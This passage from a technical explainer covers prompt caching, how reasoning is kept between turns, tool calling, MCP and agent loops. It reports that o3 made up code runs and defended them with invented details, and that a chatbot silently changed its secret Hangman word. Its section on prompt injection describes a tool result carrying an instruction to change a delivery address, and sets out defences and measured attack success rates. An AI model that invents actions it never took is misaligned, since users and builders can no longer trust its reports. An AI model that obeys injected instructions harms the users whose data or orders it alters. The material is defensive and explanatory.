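| Change | What the server processes again |
|---|---|
| A new message at the end | The new message |
| An edit to an earlier message | That message and everything after it |
| A different rule about which tools the model may choose | The conversation |
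| The current time at the start of the system message | The system message and the conversation, whenever the time changes |
| A tool's description, or the order of the tools | Everything |
| A switch to another model | Everything, since different weights produce different keys and values |

These failures are easy to miss because the replies stay just as good. Codex once listed the same tools in a different order between requests, and it still completed its tasks, but at a higher cost. Developers can catch such failures by checking the number of cached tokens that the provider reports with each reply. OpenAI gives an example of a multi-turn agent in which over 90% of input tokens came from the cache, and the 20-turn conversation above would reach 91%.

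A request can also miss the cache even when most of its text is unchanged. Anthropic saves a cache entry only at points that the developer marks or that its automatic setting selects. If the marked point comes after a timestamp that changes with each request, the developer pays to store a new entry every time, and no later request can use it. The developer can avoid this by putting the mark at the end of the text that stays the same.

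Builders are usually advised to add to the history and leave the earlier part unchanged. When the user moves to another folder, for example, Codex adds a message with the new location and leaves the original message in place. Anthropic's newer models accept system messages in the middle of a conversation, with the same authority as the one at the start, so a builder can add an instruction without losing the cache.

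This advice conflicts with removing mistakes from the transcript. If a program corrects the model's second reply just before turn 20 of the example, the server has to process at least 9,000 of the 10,600 input tokens again. Adding a correction at the end takes much less processing but leaves the error in the transcript. If the error keeps affecting later replies, reprocessing those tokens once is probably worth it.

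Google says that storing history on its server lowers costs by raising the share of tokens that come from the cache. This is plausible, since the developer's program then has fewer chances to alter the old text by accident. However, a program that resends exactly the same list can get the same cache match.

### Is the cache a memory?

The model remains stateless with prompt caching, even though the server stores results from one call and reuses them in a later one. The server can recompute every cache entry from the weights and the tokens, as the first section noted, and the later call includes those tokens. The next-token probabilities are the same with or without the cache, apart from small rounding differences. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that caching does not affect how the model generates its reply.

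If the program drops every message containing Priya's name, the model can't get the name from a cached copy of the old conversation. The server reuses a cache entry only when its tokens match the new input, so the cache saves the server from repeating work but can't add information missing from that input.

This argument would fail for a system that discarded the text but kept the keys and values and loaded them into a later call. The keys and values would then carry information that was no longer in the transcript, so under the definition in the first section they would count as part of the input, like the saved state of a recurrent model. Ordinary prompt caching does not work this way.

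However, the cache can reveal information about earlier requests. Cached text is faster and cheaper to process, so someone could send guesses and use the speed or cost to tell which ones the server had already stored. OpenAI doesn't share caches between organisations, and it lets builders give each of their customers a separate cache key, which helps prevent such probing.

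## Deciding what happens to the model's hidden reasoning between turns

The history that a program resends sometimes omits part of what the model wrote. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the user usually sees at most a summary of that work. These reasoning tokens come from the same sampling loop as the rest of the output and are in the context while the model writes its answer. The provider and the builder decide whether later calls include the reasoning tokens.

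The hidden reasoning can be long. In a sample response in OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. OpenAI gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, all billed as output. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a different model writes the readable summaries, and the model that did the reasoning never receives them. A user who reads a summary is therefore not seeing the text the model will receive on the next turn.

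### The options

Suppose a user asks about the weather in Paris (U1). The model reasons (R1) and writes a tool call (C1), which is structured text asking the program to look up the weather. The program returns the result (T1), and the model reasons again (R2) and answers (A1). The user then asks about tomorrow (U2). The model's input depends on the retention rule:

| Rule | Input after the tool result | Input at the start of the next turn |
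|---|---|---|
| Discard after every call | U1, C1, T1 | U1, C1, T1, A1, U2 |
| Keep until the turn ends | U1, R1, C1, T1 | U1, C1, T1, A1, U2 |
| Keep across turns | U1, R1, C1, T1 | U1, R1, C1, T1, R2, A1, U2 |

If the program discards R1 immediately, the model has to interpret the tool result without the reasoning that led to the tool call. Keeping the reasoning until the turn ends avoids this, and was the usual rule for some time.

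The chat template of Qwen3, an open-weight model family that Alibaba released in April 2025, applies this rule in a few lines of code. It finds the last message that a person wrote, skipping tool results, then keeps the reasoning in assistant messages after that point and removes it from earlier ones. Anyone running the model can read this code and change it.

Commercial providers have moved towards keeping more of the model's hidden reasoning between turns. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* described the older rule in October 2025, and OpenAI still described it in June 2026. By August, OpenAI was offering to carry reasoning into later turns on some models.

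| Documentation | Models | Reasoning from earlier turns |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2025 | Claude models with extended thinking | Dropped |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | GPT-5.5 and earlier reasoning models | Dropped |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | GPT-5.6 family | Kept by default |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Opus from 4.5, Sonnet from 4.6, Haiku 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models | Kept by default |

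Builders can override some of these defaults. OpenAI's reasoning.context setting accepts "current_turn" or "all_turns" on models that support both, and each response includes the value the server used. Anthropic lets builders clear old reasoning. Neither setting can restore reasoning that the program did not send or the server no longer has.

### Returning reasoning in encrypted form

A provider that stores the conversation can add the old reasoning back to the model's input itself. If the builder keeps the history instead, the provider sends the reasoning to the builder's program as an encrypted block. The program can't read the block but returns it with the next request, and the server decrypts it and adds the text to the model's input.

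In June 2026, developers who stored their own conversation history had to ask OpenAI for these blocks in every request. By November, OpenAI returned them by default. Google's *Thought signatures* describes a similar system for Gemini, in which the program should return every signature exactly as it received it. Gemini 3 models reject a request that lacks a required signature during a run of tool calls.

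Each block of reasoning is tied to the conversation that produced it. Anthropic's newest models return an error if the program has edited anything before a block. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI removes the affected reasoning and lets the request continue, and Google also leaves out reasoning that no longer matches the conversation. Anthropic explains that a user could otherwise edit the earlier conversation to get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. Competitors could then train their own models on that reasoning, which is known as distillation.

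These rules can make a model lose its reasoning while the conversation on the screen stays the same. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, can't read reasoning blocks from Claude Fable 5.1. If a user switches from Fable to Opus, Anthropic drops Fable's reasoning from requests to Opus, so Opus works from the visible messages and tool results. If the user switches back, Fable can read its old blocks again, provided the program has kept them. OpenAI's models can't read reasoning from another model family either.

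Encryption also makes it harder to delete a name or password from a conversation, because the builder can't check whether an encrypted block repeats it. Anthropic therefore advises removing every block that follows the secret's first appearance.

### What keeping or dropping reasoning costs

Reasoning that stays in the history becomes part of every later input. In the previous section's 20-turn example, each turn added 500 tokens and the total input was 117,000 tokens. If the model also writes 1,000 reasoning tokens per turn and the program keeps them all, d rises from 500 to 1,500:

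T = 20 × 1,100 + 1,500 × (20 × 19)/2 = 307,000

At Claude Fable 5.2's prices with caching, the input would cost about $0.35 instead of $0.13. Writing the 20,000 reasoning tokens costs $0.80 under either rule, so keeping them costs much less than producing them. The space they take in the context window may matter more in a long task.

Dropping reasoning can also waste money, because removing R1 from the middle of the history breaks the cache match. The model may then use new tokens to work out the same things again.

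Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that made its coding agent drop reasoning by mistake. On 26 March 2026, the company shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the program cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of using tools, the program dropped even the current turn's reasoning.

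The model still had its earlier edits and tool calls in context, but not the reasoning behind them. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Anthropic also thinks the resulting cache misses caused some users to reach their usage limits sooner than expected. The company took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

This is useful evidence from real work, but it doesn't isolate the effect of one change. Anthropic also set Claude Code's default reasoning effort lower between 4 March and 7 April, so for most of the period either or both changes could have made the agent worse.

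Anthropic's documentation says, without giving measurements, that keeping reasoning does not hurt performance. This may be true on average, but the previous section described how a model's earlier replies can make its later ones worse. It would be a little surprising if old reasoning never did the same.

### Why a chatbot may not have a secret word

A model cannot do some tasks properly if the only record of a decision is in discarded reasoning. In Hangman, for example, the host thinks of a word and the player guesses letters. If a model playing host chooses the word in its reasoning and the program then drops that reasoning, the next call contains the blanks but not the word.

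Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, turn this into a general argument. Let xₜ be the user's message at turn t, yₜ the model's reply, and Hₜ the public history up to that point:

Hₜ = (x₁, y₁, …, xₜ, yₜ)

A public-only chat agent is one whose reply depends only on this history and the new message. It may choose among replies at random, with probabilities π:

yₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

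In a private state interactive task, the agent first chooses a secret s from a set D. The rules then determine the correct reply at every turn, R(s, Hₜ₋₁, xₜ). In Hangman, s is the word, D is the dictionary, and R gives the positions of the guessed letter.

Baldelli and colleagues want such an agent to have two properties. Hidden-state consistency means that all its replies are correct for one fixed secret. Public underdetermination means that until the rules of the game settle the answer, at least one other secret also fits everything the agent has said. They prove that no public-only agent can guarantee both.

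For example, suppose the board shows "_ a _ e", both "game" and "cake" are still possible, and the player guesses M. The host must fill in the M if the word is "game" and say there isn't one if it is "cake". The model receives the same text in both cases, so it confirms the M with the same probability p. It answers correctly with probability p if the word is "game" and 1 − p if it is "cake". These can't both equal 1, so even choosing replies at random can't make the model correct in both cases every time.

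The proof has a gap, though. It compares two situations with different secrets while holding the model's behaviour fixed, which makes sense if something outside the transcript chose the word. But a model could work out the word from the transcript. For example, a host could arrive at "planet" afresh on every turn. All its replies would be correct for that word, and for most of the game they would also fit other words. This host meets both definitions as written, even though it has no private memory.

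So the argument shows only that a public-only agent can't host the game correctly for every possible secret, not that it can't host the game at all. Such a host could even vary the word between games by computing it from the exact wording of the player's first message. Anyone who knew the method could work out the word, but an ordinary player would not.

The rhyme planning described in the first section suggests one way a language model might do this. Activity at the line break represented "rabbit", and activity at the end of a model's opening message in Hangman might likewise already represent a particular word, which every later call would compute again. But if the model sampled the word while reasoning, no record of that random choice remains once the reasoning is removed, so the model will arrive at the same word again only if it gives that word a high probability.

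### Testing models on Hangman

Baldelli and colleagues tested whether models keep to one word. They used two sizes each of gpt-oss and Qwen3, which are open-weight reasoning models. A simple program played against each model, asking it to choose a word privately and then guessing letters.

After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into separate branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate, and allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer. The five candidates included the revealed word, and all were meant to fit the letters shown so far. The model passed if it confirmed the revealed word, rejected the other four, and had not already given the word away. The researchers ran 50 games for each combination of model and memory system.

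They also ran a second task, in which the model played a patient with a hidden illness and a medical trainee asked about symptoms. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the four models:

| What the model received besides the public conversation | Hangman | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Text retrieved by one of four existing memory systems | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| All its earlier reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
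| A private note that the model rewrote when it chose to | 12–78% | 14–50% |
| A private note rewritten after every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The scores without private memory are about what guessing would produce. A model that answered each question at random, saying "yes" a fifth of the time, would pass with probability 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 8%.

This also answers the objection to the theorem, at least for these models. They did have favourite words when asked to reveal the secret: gpt-oss-120b most often said "planet", the smaller gpt-oss "python", and the two Qwen models "elephant" and "apple". A model could in principle escape the theorem with such a word, but only if it also used the word to answer every other question about the game, and these models rarely did. Without memory, gpt-oss-120b passed only 12% of its games, usually failing because it confirmed several words.

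The existing memory systems failed because they stored only the public conversation. One had recorded that the user wanted to play Hangman and had guessed H, B and I. The secret word had never appeared in the messages, so the system could not retrieve it.

The private note was usually under 100 tokens, about a tenth the length of the full reasoning. After each reply, the program made a separate call to the model to update the note, gave it access to that turn's reasoning, and then discarded the reasoning. A typical note contained the secret word, the letters guessed and the number of lives left. Models did worse when they had to decide for themselves whether to update the note, especially Qwen3 32B, which fell from 92% to 12% in Hangman.

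The Hangman result seems solid. When the researchers moved the branching point to two, six or eight turns for gpt-oss-120b, the model still scored at most 18% without memory and at least 94% with either its full reasoning or the regularly updated note. The diagnosis results are less clear. Qwen3 32B never scored above 20% there under any system, largely because it tended to name the illness openly, which private memory doesn't prevent.

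The diagnosis task matters more in practice than Hangman. A student who practises on a simulated patient could get answers that fit no single illness, and would have no easy way to notice.

Baldelli and colleagues also tried Hangman on three commercial chatbots on 25 November 2025. Gemini 3's reasoning summary showed it choosing "GALAXY" on the first turn. When the player guessed A, the next turn's summary gave the word as "JUNGLE", and the chatbot answered that there was no A. This was one conversation, but it shows the failure directly.

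ChatGPT and Claude also played along. When the researchers asked all three chatbots to be completely honest and to admit it if they could not see the word, they admitted that they had no stored word. This is little evidence of whether they would have said so unprompted. Gemini then offered to publish a hash of a new word, a code that anyone can check against the word but cannot easily turn back into it. The player could then detect a change of word, but the model would still need the word to be written down somewhere to recover it.

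### What persisted reasoning changes

A model that receives its earlier reasoning is no longer a public-only agent, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. If GPT-5.6 chooses a word in its reasoning and the program preserves that reasoning, the word is in the input on the next turn. The model is still stateless, since it reads the word as text, but its transcript now includes hidden reasoning that the user's doesn't.

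The Hangman scores with full reasoning suggest that this is usually enough to keep the game consistent. But it only works if the model wrote the word down in its reasoning, and current models don't reason before every reply. According to Anthropic, Claude may skip reasoning on simple requests, and choosing a word for a game could easily count as one. The word can also disappear when the user switches models or the program edits the history. A builder who needs the secret kept reliably should store it outside the model and add it to each request, as with the private note.

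The study's description of chatbots as always discarding their reasoning is now out of date for many models, though it still holds for some of those tested. Under Anthropic's current rules, for instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 keeps its reasoning only until the turn ends.

### Does dropped reasoning explain made-up actions?

Discarding reasoning also affects what a model can truthfully report about its own work. In April 2025, the nonprofit research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a study of an OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers gave o3 no tools for running code, but it often claimed to have run code anyway. In 71 transcripts, it claimed to have run code on its own laptop. When users questioned such claims, o3 tended to defend them by inventing more details.

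Transluce suggested several possible causes. Some apply to language models in general:

- Models produce plausible falsehoods.
- They tend to go along with what a user seems to assume.
- Training may reward answers that look good to a grader.
- A model trained with tools may behave as if it still has them when they are missing.

Two other explanations are specific to reasoning models. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers does little to train a model to disclose its guesses. OpenAI also dropped o3's reasoning after each turn, so when a user asked how o3 had reached an earlier answer, that reasoning was no longer in the model's input.

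Transluce found that OpenAI's reasoning models made false claims about running code more often than its other models did. This fits both of the last two explanations, so we can't use it to decide which is right.

Dropped reasoning convincingly explains part of the behaviour. If a user asks "How did you calculate that?" and the calculation is gone, the model can only reply that it doesn't know or make up a plausible story. But dropped reasoning can't explain a false claim in the first reply, when all the reasoning is still in the context. It also doesn't explain why o3 gave the story about a laptop instead of replying that it didn't know.

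The later Hangman results support the same conclusion. GPT-5.1 said in its first reply that it was thinking of a secret word, although it had produced no visible reasoning and had no earlier turn to forget. When the researchers removed the reasoning from both gpt-oss models, the smaller one typically denied that any of the candidates was its word, while the larger one often confirmed several. Removing the reasoning leaves a model with no record of a word, but how it responds probably depends mostly on training.

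None of this measures how much dropped reasoning contributed to o3's claims. Builders can now run a much better test on models that support both of OpenAI's settings. They could ask a model the same follow-up questions about its earlier work under "current_turn" and under "all_turns", and count the invented actions in each set of conversations.

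## Letting the model call tools

A language model outputs only text, so it can't look up a parcel, send an email or issue a refund itself. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." To request an action, the model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and gives its arguments. The harness, the program around the model, reads the call and decides whether to run the function.

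Without tools, the user has to do this work by hand. Granados (2026) describes the usual pattern in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*. The model lists steps, the user carries them out one at a time, and the model has to guess at anything the user doesn't report back.

### One call in full

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot, "Where is order 1042?" The builder has written a function that looks up orders. The builder describes it to the model with a name, a purpose and a schema, which lists the arguments and their types:

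```
{
  "name": "get_order_status",
  "description": "Get the delivery status of a customer's order.
                  Use only if the customer gave an order number.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "integer",
                   "description": "Order number, e.g. 2210"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
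}
```

The harness sends this description with the messages, and the provider's software turns it into text in the model's context. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the text goes into the system message in a syntax the model has been trained on, and builders pay for it as input tokens. OpenAI has published the syntax for its gpt-oss models, which looks like a type declaration in a programming language. Those models would read roughly this in the developer message:

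```
namespace functions {
// Get the delivery status of a customer's order.
// Use only if the customer gave an order number.
type get_order_status = (_: {
// Order number, e.g. 2210
order_id: number,
}) => any;
}
```

The model never receives the function's code. If the description is wrong, the model can't find out until it reads a result.

A gpt-oss model would now write a message in the commentary channel, addressed to get_order_status, with this as its content:

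```
{"order_id": 1042}
```

It then writes the special token that ends a tool call, and the serving software stops generating text. The software recognises the call by its markers and passes it to the harness as an entry with an identifier:

```
{"type": "function_call", "call_id": "call_1",
 "name": "get_order_status", "arguments": "{\"order_id\": 1042}"}
```

Before running anything, the harness checks that the function exists, that the arguments fit the schema, and that this customer is allowed to see order 1042. The builder shouldn't rely on the model for the permission check. OpenAI advises against making the model fill in anything the program already knows, so the schema has no field for the customer's identity. The function gets the identity from the login, so it can refuse to show someone else's order whatever the model writes.

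If the checks succeed, the harness runs the function and adds the result to the history under the same identifier:

```
{"type": "function_call_output", "call_id": "call_1",
 "output": "{\"status\": \"in transit\", \"depot\": \"Leeds\",
             \"expected\": \"2026-12-08\"}"}
```

The harness calls the model again with the instructions, the tool description, the question, the tool call and its result. This time the model writes ordinary text: "Order 1042 is in transit. It has reached Leeds and should arrive on 8 December."

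Answering this question took two model calls, and the model did not wait for the database between them. If the harness had run the lookup an hour later, the second call would have received the same text.

A model can also write several calls at once. If the customer asks about orders 1042 and 1043, the model can request both lookups together. The second may finish first, but the identifiers show which call each result belongs to. Developers can let the model choose whether to call tools and which ones, require at least one call, force a particular function or forbid calls.

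Some tools run on the provider's servers. Anthropic, for example, runs web search and code execution tools, so one request from the builder may lead to several searches before a response comes back. The model still only writes the calls, and the provider's software acts as the harness.

### How models learn to write calls

An early method was *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had a language model insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, such as a call to a calculator just before a percentage. They ran each call and kept it only if the result made the following text easier to predict:

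min(L(no call), L(call without result)) − L(call with result) ≥ τ

Here L is the loss on the tokens that follow, and τ is a threshold. If the three losses are 1.6, 1.5 and 0.4, the call lowers the loss by 1.1 and stays in the text when τ is 1. The researchers then trained the model on the text with the remaining calls. It learned when a tool was useful without people labeling each case. But it learned each call separately, so it couldn't pass one tool's result to another.

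Commercial interfaces followed soon after. The course page *Function Calling Mechanism Explained* dates OpenAI's first to June 2023. Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* describes an early format in which developers defined functions in the prompt, and recommends a newer, more reliable format.

Reinforcement learning lets a model practise whole tasks. The model writes a call, a program runs or simulates the tool, and the model continues from the result until it finishes. The score depends on the outcome, such as whether a test order received exactly one refund. Training normally treats tool results only as context, just as chat training treats user messages. Unlike Toolformer's filter, this method can reward a model for recovering from an error or for using one result to choose the next call.

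Training a model on a specific tool seems to help the model use it. Anthropic publishes definitions for common tools such as a command shell and a text editor, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful attempts that used them. The company says Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing, though it gives no figures. A builder is probably better off using the published definition than writing a neater one.

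### What constrained decoding guarantees

Training makes well-formed calls likely, but the model can still leave out a bracket or put text where a number belongs. Constrained decoding prevents this during sampling. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to text that fits the schema, and gives all others a probability of zero:

qᵢ = aᵢpᵢ / Σⱼ aⱼpⱼ

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for token i, and aᵢ is 1 if the schema allows that token and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model is about to write the value of order_id and gives a probability of 0.60 to 1042, 0.05 to 1024, 0.25 to a quotation mark and 0.10 to "null" (treating each number as one token). The schema requires an integer, so the software excludes the last two. The probability of 1042 rises to 0.60/0.65, or about 0.92, and that of the wrong number, 1024, rises to about 0.08.

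OpenAI calls this strict mode and recommends always using it. Strict mode guarantees only the format of a call, and a reply that reaches its length limit can still end partway through one.

Constrained decoding can force a model to invent a value. If a customer asks "Where is my order?" without giving an order number and the model starts a call anyway, it has to make one up, because the schema above allows only an integer in that field. The builder can avoid this by having the model ask for the number first, or by allowing "null" in the field. Strict mode requires the schema to list every field as required, so builders have to allow "null" to make a field optional.

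The software also checks one token at a time, which can distort the choice between valid values. Suppose the only valid regions are "north" and "south-east", and the model gives "south" a probability of 0.7 and "north" 0.3. After "south", the model would add "-east" only 1% of the time, but the schema allows nothing else, so the software produces "south-east" 70% of the time. If the software had let the model write freely and kept only valid answers, about 2% of them (0.007/0.307) would have been "south-east". A model that has read the list of valid regions will usually avoid this problem. However, OpenAI warns that a model writing under a custom grammar can drift into long or repetitive output that follows the grammar but has the wrong meaning.

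Schemas also leave out conventions. For example, a due date field may accept any text without showing whether the service expects "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024". Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* recommends adding sample calls to the tool's description. In the company's internal tests, this raised accuracy on complex arguments from 72% to 90%.

### The Model Context Protocol

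Connecting each of ten applications separately to each of twenty services would take 200 connectors. With a shared standard, each application and each service needs only one, for a total of 30. Anthropic introduced such a standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in 2024. Its maintainers report close to half a billion downloads a month across their main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026), though this isn't a count of users.

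A service that supports MCP runs a server, and the harness contains a client. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client sends a tools/list request to get the names, descriptions and schemas of the available tools, and a tools/call request to run one of them. MCP covers only this exchange between harness and server. The harness still puts the descriptions into the context, and the model writes the same kind of call as before. In an example from Bolin, Codex lists a weather tool from an MCP server as an ordinary function whose name begins with "mcp__weather__".

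The current version of the Model Context Protocol is dated 28 July 2026, and the next is planned for 30 March 2027. According to *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the main change was to remove sessions, which had let a server keep track of a client between requests. Each request now carries everything the server needs to interpret it, so any copy of the server can answer.

Some tools still have to keep state between calls. A shop's server might create a basket and return a handle such as "bsk_a1b2c3", which the model copies into later calls to add items. The basket stays on the server, but the handle is in the transcript. If the harness drops the message containing the handle, the model can no longer refer to the basket, even though it still exists. The maintainers found that handles worked better than hidden session state, because the model can read them and pass them between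 tools. A handle doesn't prove that the caller may use the basket, so the server should check the caller's permission on every call.

A tool may also need input from the user partway through a call, such as approval for a cost. The server then replies with a request for that input. The harness asks the user and repeats the call with the answer attached.

### Working with hundreds of tools

MCP makes it easy to connect more tools than a model can handle well. In an example from Anthropic, the definitions of 58 tools from five servers took up about 55,000 tokens before the user had typed anything. GitHub's 35 tools used about 26,000 tokens, and Slack's 11 used about 21,000, or roughly 1,900 per tool. Anthropic has seen tool definitions take up 134,000 tokens in its own systems.

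Prompt caching removes much of the expense. At the Claude Fable 5.2 prices given earlier, storing 55,000 tokens in the cache costs about $0.55, and reading them back costs about $0.01 per call. But the definitions still take up space in the context window, and the model still has to choose among the tools. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, Claude gets worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50. OpenAI suggests starting a turn with fewer than 20.

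Builders have three main options:

| Approach | What enters the context | Token counts from Anthropic | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load every definition | All tool descriptions | About 77,000 before any work, with over 50 tools | The model has more tools to confuse |
| Search for tools | A search tool, then the few definitions it finds | About 8,700 in the same setup | Each search adds a step and can miss the right tool |
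| Let the model write a program | The program and its final output | Average use on complex research tasks fell from 43,588 to 27,297 | The model doesn't see the intermediate results |

In the second approach, the harness still sends every definition to the provider, but the model at first receives only a search tool and a few common ones. When it searches for "order", the provider adds up to five matching definitions at that point in the conversation. The earlier text stays the same, so the cache still matches. Anthropic lets a harness hold back up to 10,000 tools this way.

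In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, tool search raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. The newer model gained much less, which suggests that models are getting better at handling long lists of tools and that the benefit may be even smaller today. Search still saves tokens however well the model handles long lists. Anthropic says loading every tool is typically faster when there are fewer than about ten.

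Good descriptions matter more when the model has to search for tools. If the order tool were called "query_db" and its description said only "Execute query", a search for deliveries would miss it. The model might then tell the customer that it can't look up orders.

In the third approach, the model writes code that calls the tools. In Anthropic's example, the task is to find which members of a 20-person team have exceeded their travel budget. With ordinary calls, over 2,000 lines of expenses enter the context and the model has to add them up. A script can instead fetch the expenses, add them up and return only the names and amounts for people who are over budget. The script runs in an isolated environment and pauses whenever it needs a tool, so the harness still receives each call and can refuse it.

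The savings vary a lot. In an example from Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, token use falls from 150,000 to 2,000 because the model reads only the definitions it needs. The average saving in the table above was 37%, which is probably a better guide for mixed work. According to Anthropic's current guide to this method, *编程式工具调用* (Chinese edition), adding the method to basic search tools improved search benchmark results by an average of 11% and used 24% fewer input tokens.

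The method works well when the steps are predictable. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* recommends direct calls when each result should influence what the model does next, and by default for actions that change data or need approval. Otherwise, a script that loops over 20 customers could issue 20 refunds before the model reads any of the results.

### How tool calls go wrong

According to Anthropic, the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and giving it incorrect arguments, especially when tools have similar names, such as notification-send-user and notification-send-channel. Other failures involve the result, or the absence of one:

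| Failure | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The model calls a refund tool when the customer asks about delivery | The call in the history doesn't fit the request |
| Invented argument | The customer gives no order number, and the model supplies 1042 | The number appears in the call but nowhere earlier in the conversation |
| Claimed call that never happened | The reply says "I've refunded you" | The history contains no refund call |
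| Error taken for data | The function returns "Service down, last update 3 May", and the model says the parcel moved on 3 May | The reply is confident, but the result contains an error message |

The user may not notice anything wrong in any of these cases, because the reply reads normally. The harness's record of calls and results contains the evidence, so a builder should keep that record and compare replies with it. A simple program can check that every claimed refund has a matching call and a successful result. The same kind of check would catch false claims about running code, like those o3 made.

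Bad descriptions cause some of these errors. In Bolin's example of Codex's tools, get-forecast takes a latitude and longitude but is described as getting weather alerts for a US state. A model choosing between a forecast and an alert would have to guess whether the name or the description is correct.

MCP lets servers distinguish errors from data. When a tool fails, the server returns the error message with a field called isError set to true. The harness should pass such errors to the model, because a useful message lets it correct the call. For instance, if a booking tool rejects a past date and gives today's date, the model can try again with a later one. Servers report errors in the request itself, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist, through a separate channel, because the model is less likely to be able to fix them. The harness has to preserve these distinctions when it writes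 the result into the context.

Retrying a tool call can also cause harm. If a refund goes through but the confirmation gets lost, the model may reasonably call the tool again. The new call has a new identifier, so the harness can't detect the repeat from the identifier alone. The refund function itself needs to check that order 1042 hasn't already been refunded.

### Instructions hidden in tool results

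Tools often return text that a stranger wrote, such as a web page, an email or a product review. Suppose the delivery record for order 1042 includes a note with a request to change the delivery address. An employee would probably see that the note has no authority, but the model may follow it and write a well-formed call to change the address, which looks like any other call the harness receives. This is called prompt injection.

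The harness marks the note as part of a tool result, but as with the system message, only training makes the model respect that marking, and the training can fail. The model also can't ignore all instructions in tool results, because some tasks require following them. A user who asks for help installing a program usually wants the model to follow the installation guide it finds.

Constrained decoding doesn't help here, since a harmful call can fit the schema perfectly. Training models to distrust instructions in tool results makes attacks less likely to work, and so does screening the results with a second model, but both can miss some. Other defences limit what a successful attack can do:

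- The harness can offer only the tools that the task needs. OpenAI lets builders restrict which tools the model may call without changing the list of definitions, so the cache still matches.
- The harness can ask the user before sensitive actions. Under the MCP specification, a person should always be able to refuse a call, and should see its arguments before they go to the server, so that private data doesn't leave unnoticed.
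- The harness can distrust the server's own account of its tools. MCP clients must treat the notes a server provides about how a tool behaves as untrusted unless they trust the server.
- Builders can run tools in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks they can reach. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only its own shell tool, so tools from MCP servers need their own protection.

Approval is a weaker safeguard when the user has to confirm dozens of calls, because people stop reading the requests. It is better to ask rarely, and only about actions that are hard to undo.

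In *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (November 2025), Anthropic reported that attacks in its own tests succeeded about 1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 with added safeguards, and called this a meaningful risk. It has since deprecated that model, and newer ones may do better. But even a low rate matters for a system that reads a lot of untrusted text. If each malicious page had an independent 1% chance of success, a model that read 100 of them would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of following the instructions on at least one.

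A builder should therefore assume that an attack will sometimes work, and decide in advance what the model's calls can do. If the shop's chatbot can only read the customer's own orders, no note in a delivery record can make it change an address.

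## Putting tool calls in a loop to make an agent

The shop's chatbot in the previous section needed two model calls and one lookup to answer a question. An agent repeats that exchange, and the model chooses each new action after reading the result of the last one. The program that does this is short:

```
history = [instructions, tool descriptions, permissions, environment]
repeat:                                  # outer loop: one turn
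    add the user's message to history
    repeat:                              # inner loop: one model call
        output = model(history)
        add output to history
        if output contains no tool call:
            show output to the user
            leave the inner loop
        for each tool call in output:
            if the harness allows the call:
                result = run the call
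            else:
                result = the reason for refusing it
            add result to history
        if the run has reached its limit:
            tell the user and leave the inner loop
```

The outer loop is the chat loop described earlier, which runs once for each user message. The inner loop runs once for each model call, which can be hundreds of times in a single turn, and nobody writes its sequence of actions in advance.

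Shunyu Yao and colleagues published an early description of this loop in 2022 and called it ReAct. The model alternated between writing a thought, taking an action and reading the resulting observation. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, still uses the name for a very simple harness in which it runs some of its tests. The agent acts, sees the result and repeats.

### One task in Codex

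In January 2026, Bolin followed one request through OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The user asks it to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model's first input contains these parts, in this order:

| Part | Who supplies it | Content |
|---|---|---|
| System message | OpenAI's server | Text that Codex does not control |
| Tool descriptions | Codex, OpenAI and the user | A command shell, a planning tool, web search and any tools from the user's MCP servers |
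| Instructions | Codex, unless the user's settings name another file | General rules, written for the particular model |
| Permissions | Codex | Which folders the agent can write to, what network access it has, and when to ask the user |
| Developer instructions (optional) | The user's settings file | Extra rules |
| User instructions (optional) | Several sources, with more specific ones later | Preferences and project rules |
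| Environment | Codex | The current folder and the type of shell |
| User's message | The user | The request for a diagram |

Codex sends the environment description in the user role, so the model reads a "user message" that the user never typed.

In Bolin's example, the model reasons, then calls the shell to print the README. Codex runs the command and adds the encrypted reasoning, the tool call and the file's contents to the history. It then calls the model again. The second input begins with the entire first input, which preserves the cache match. Further calls can edit the file in the same way.

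The turn ends when the model writes a message with no tool call, such as a report that it has added the diagram or a question to the user. The main product of the turn is the changed file, which the message may describe incorrectly. When the user replies that the diagram is missing the bike shed, Codex adds the reply to the history and the inner loop starts again.

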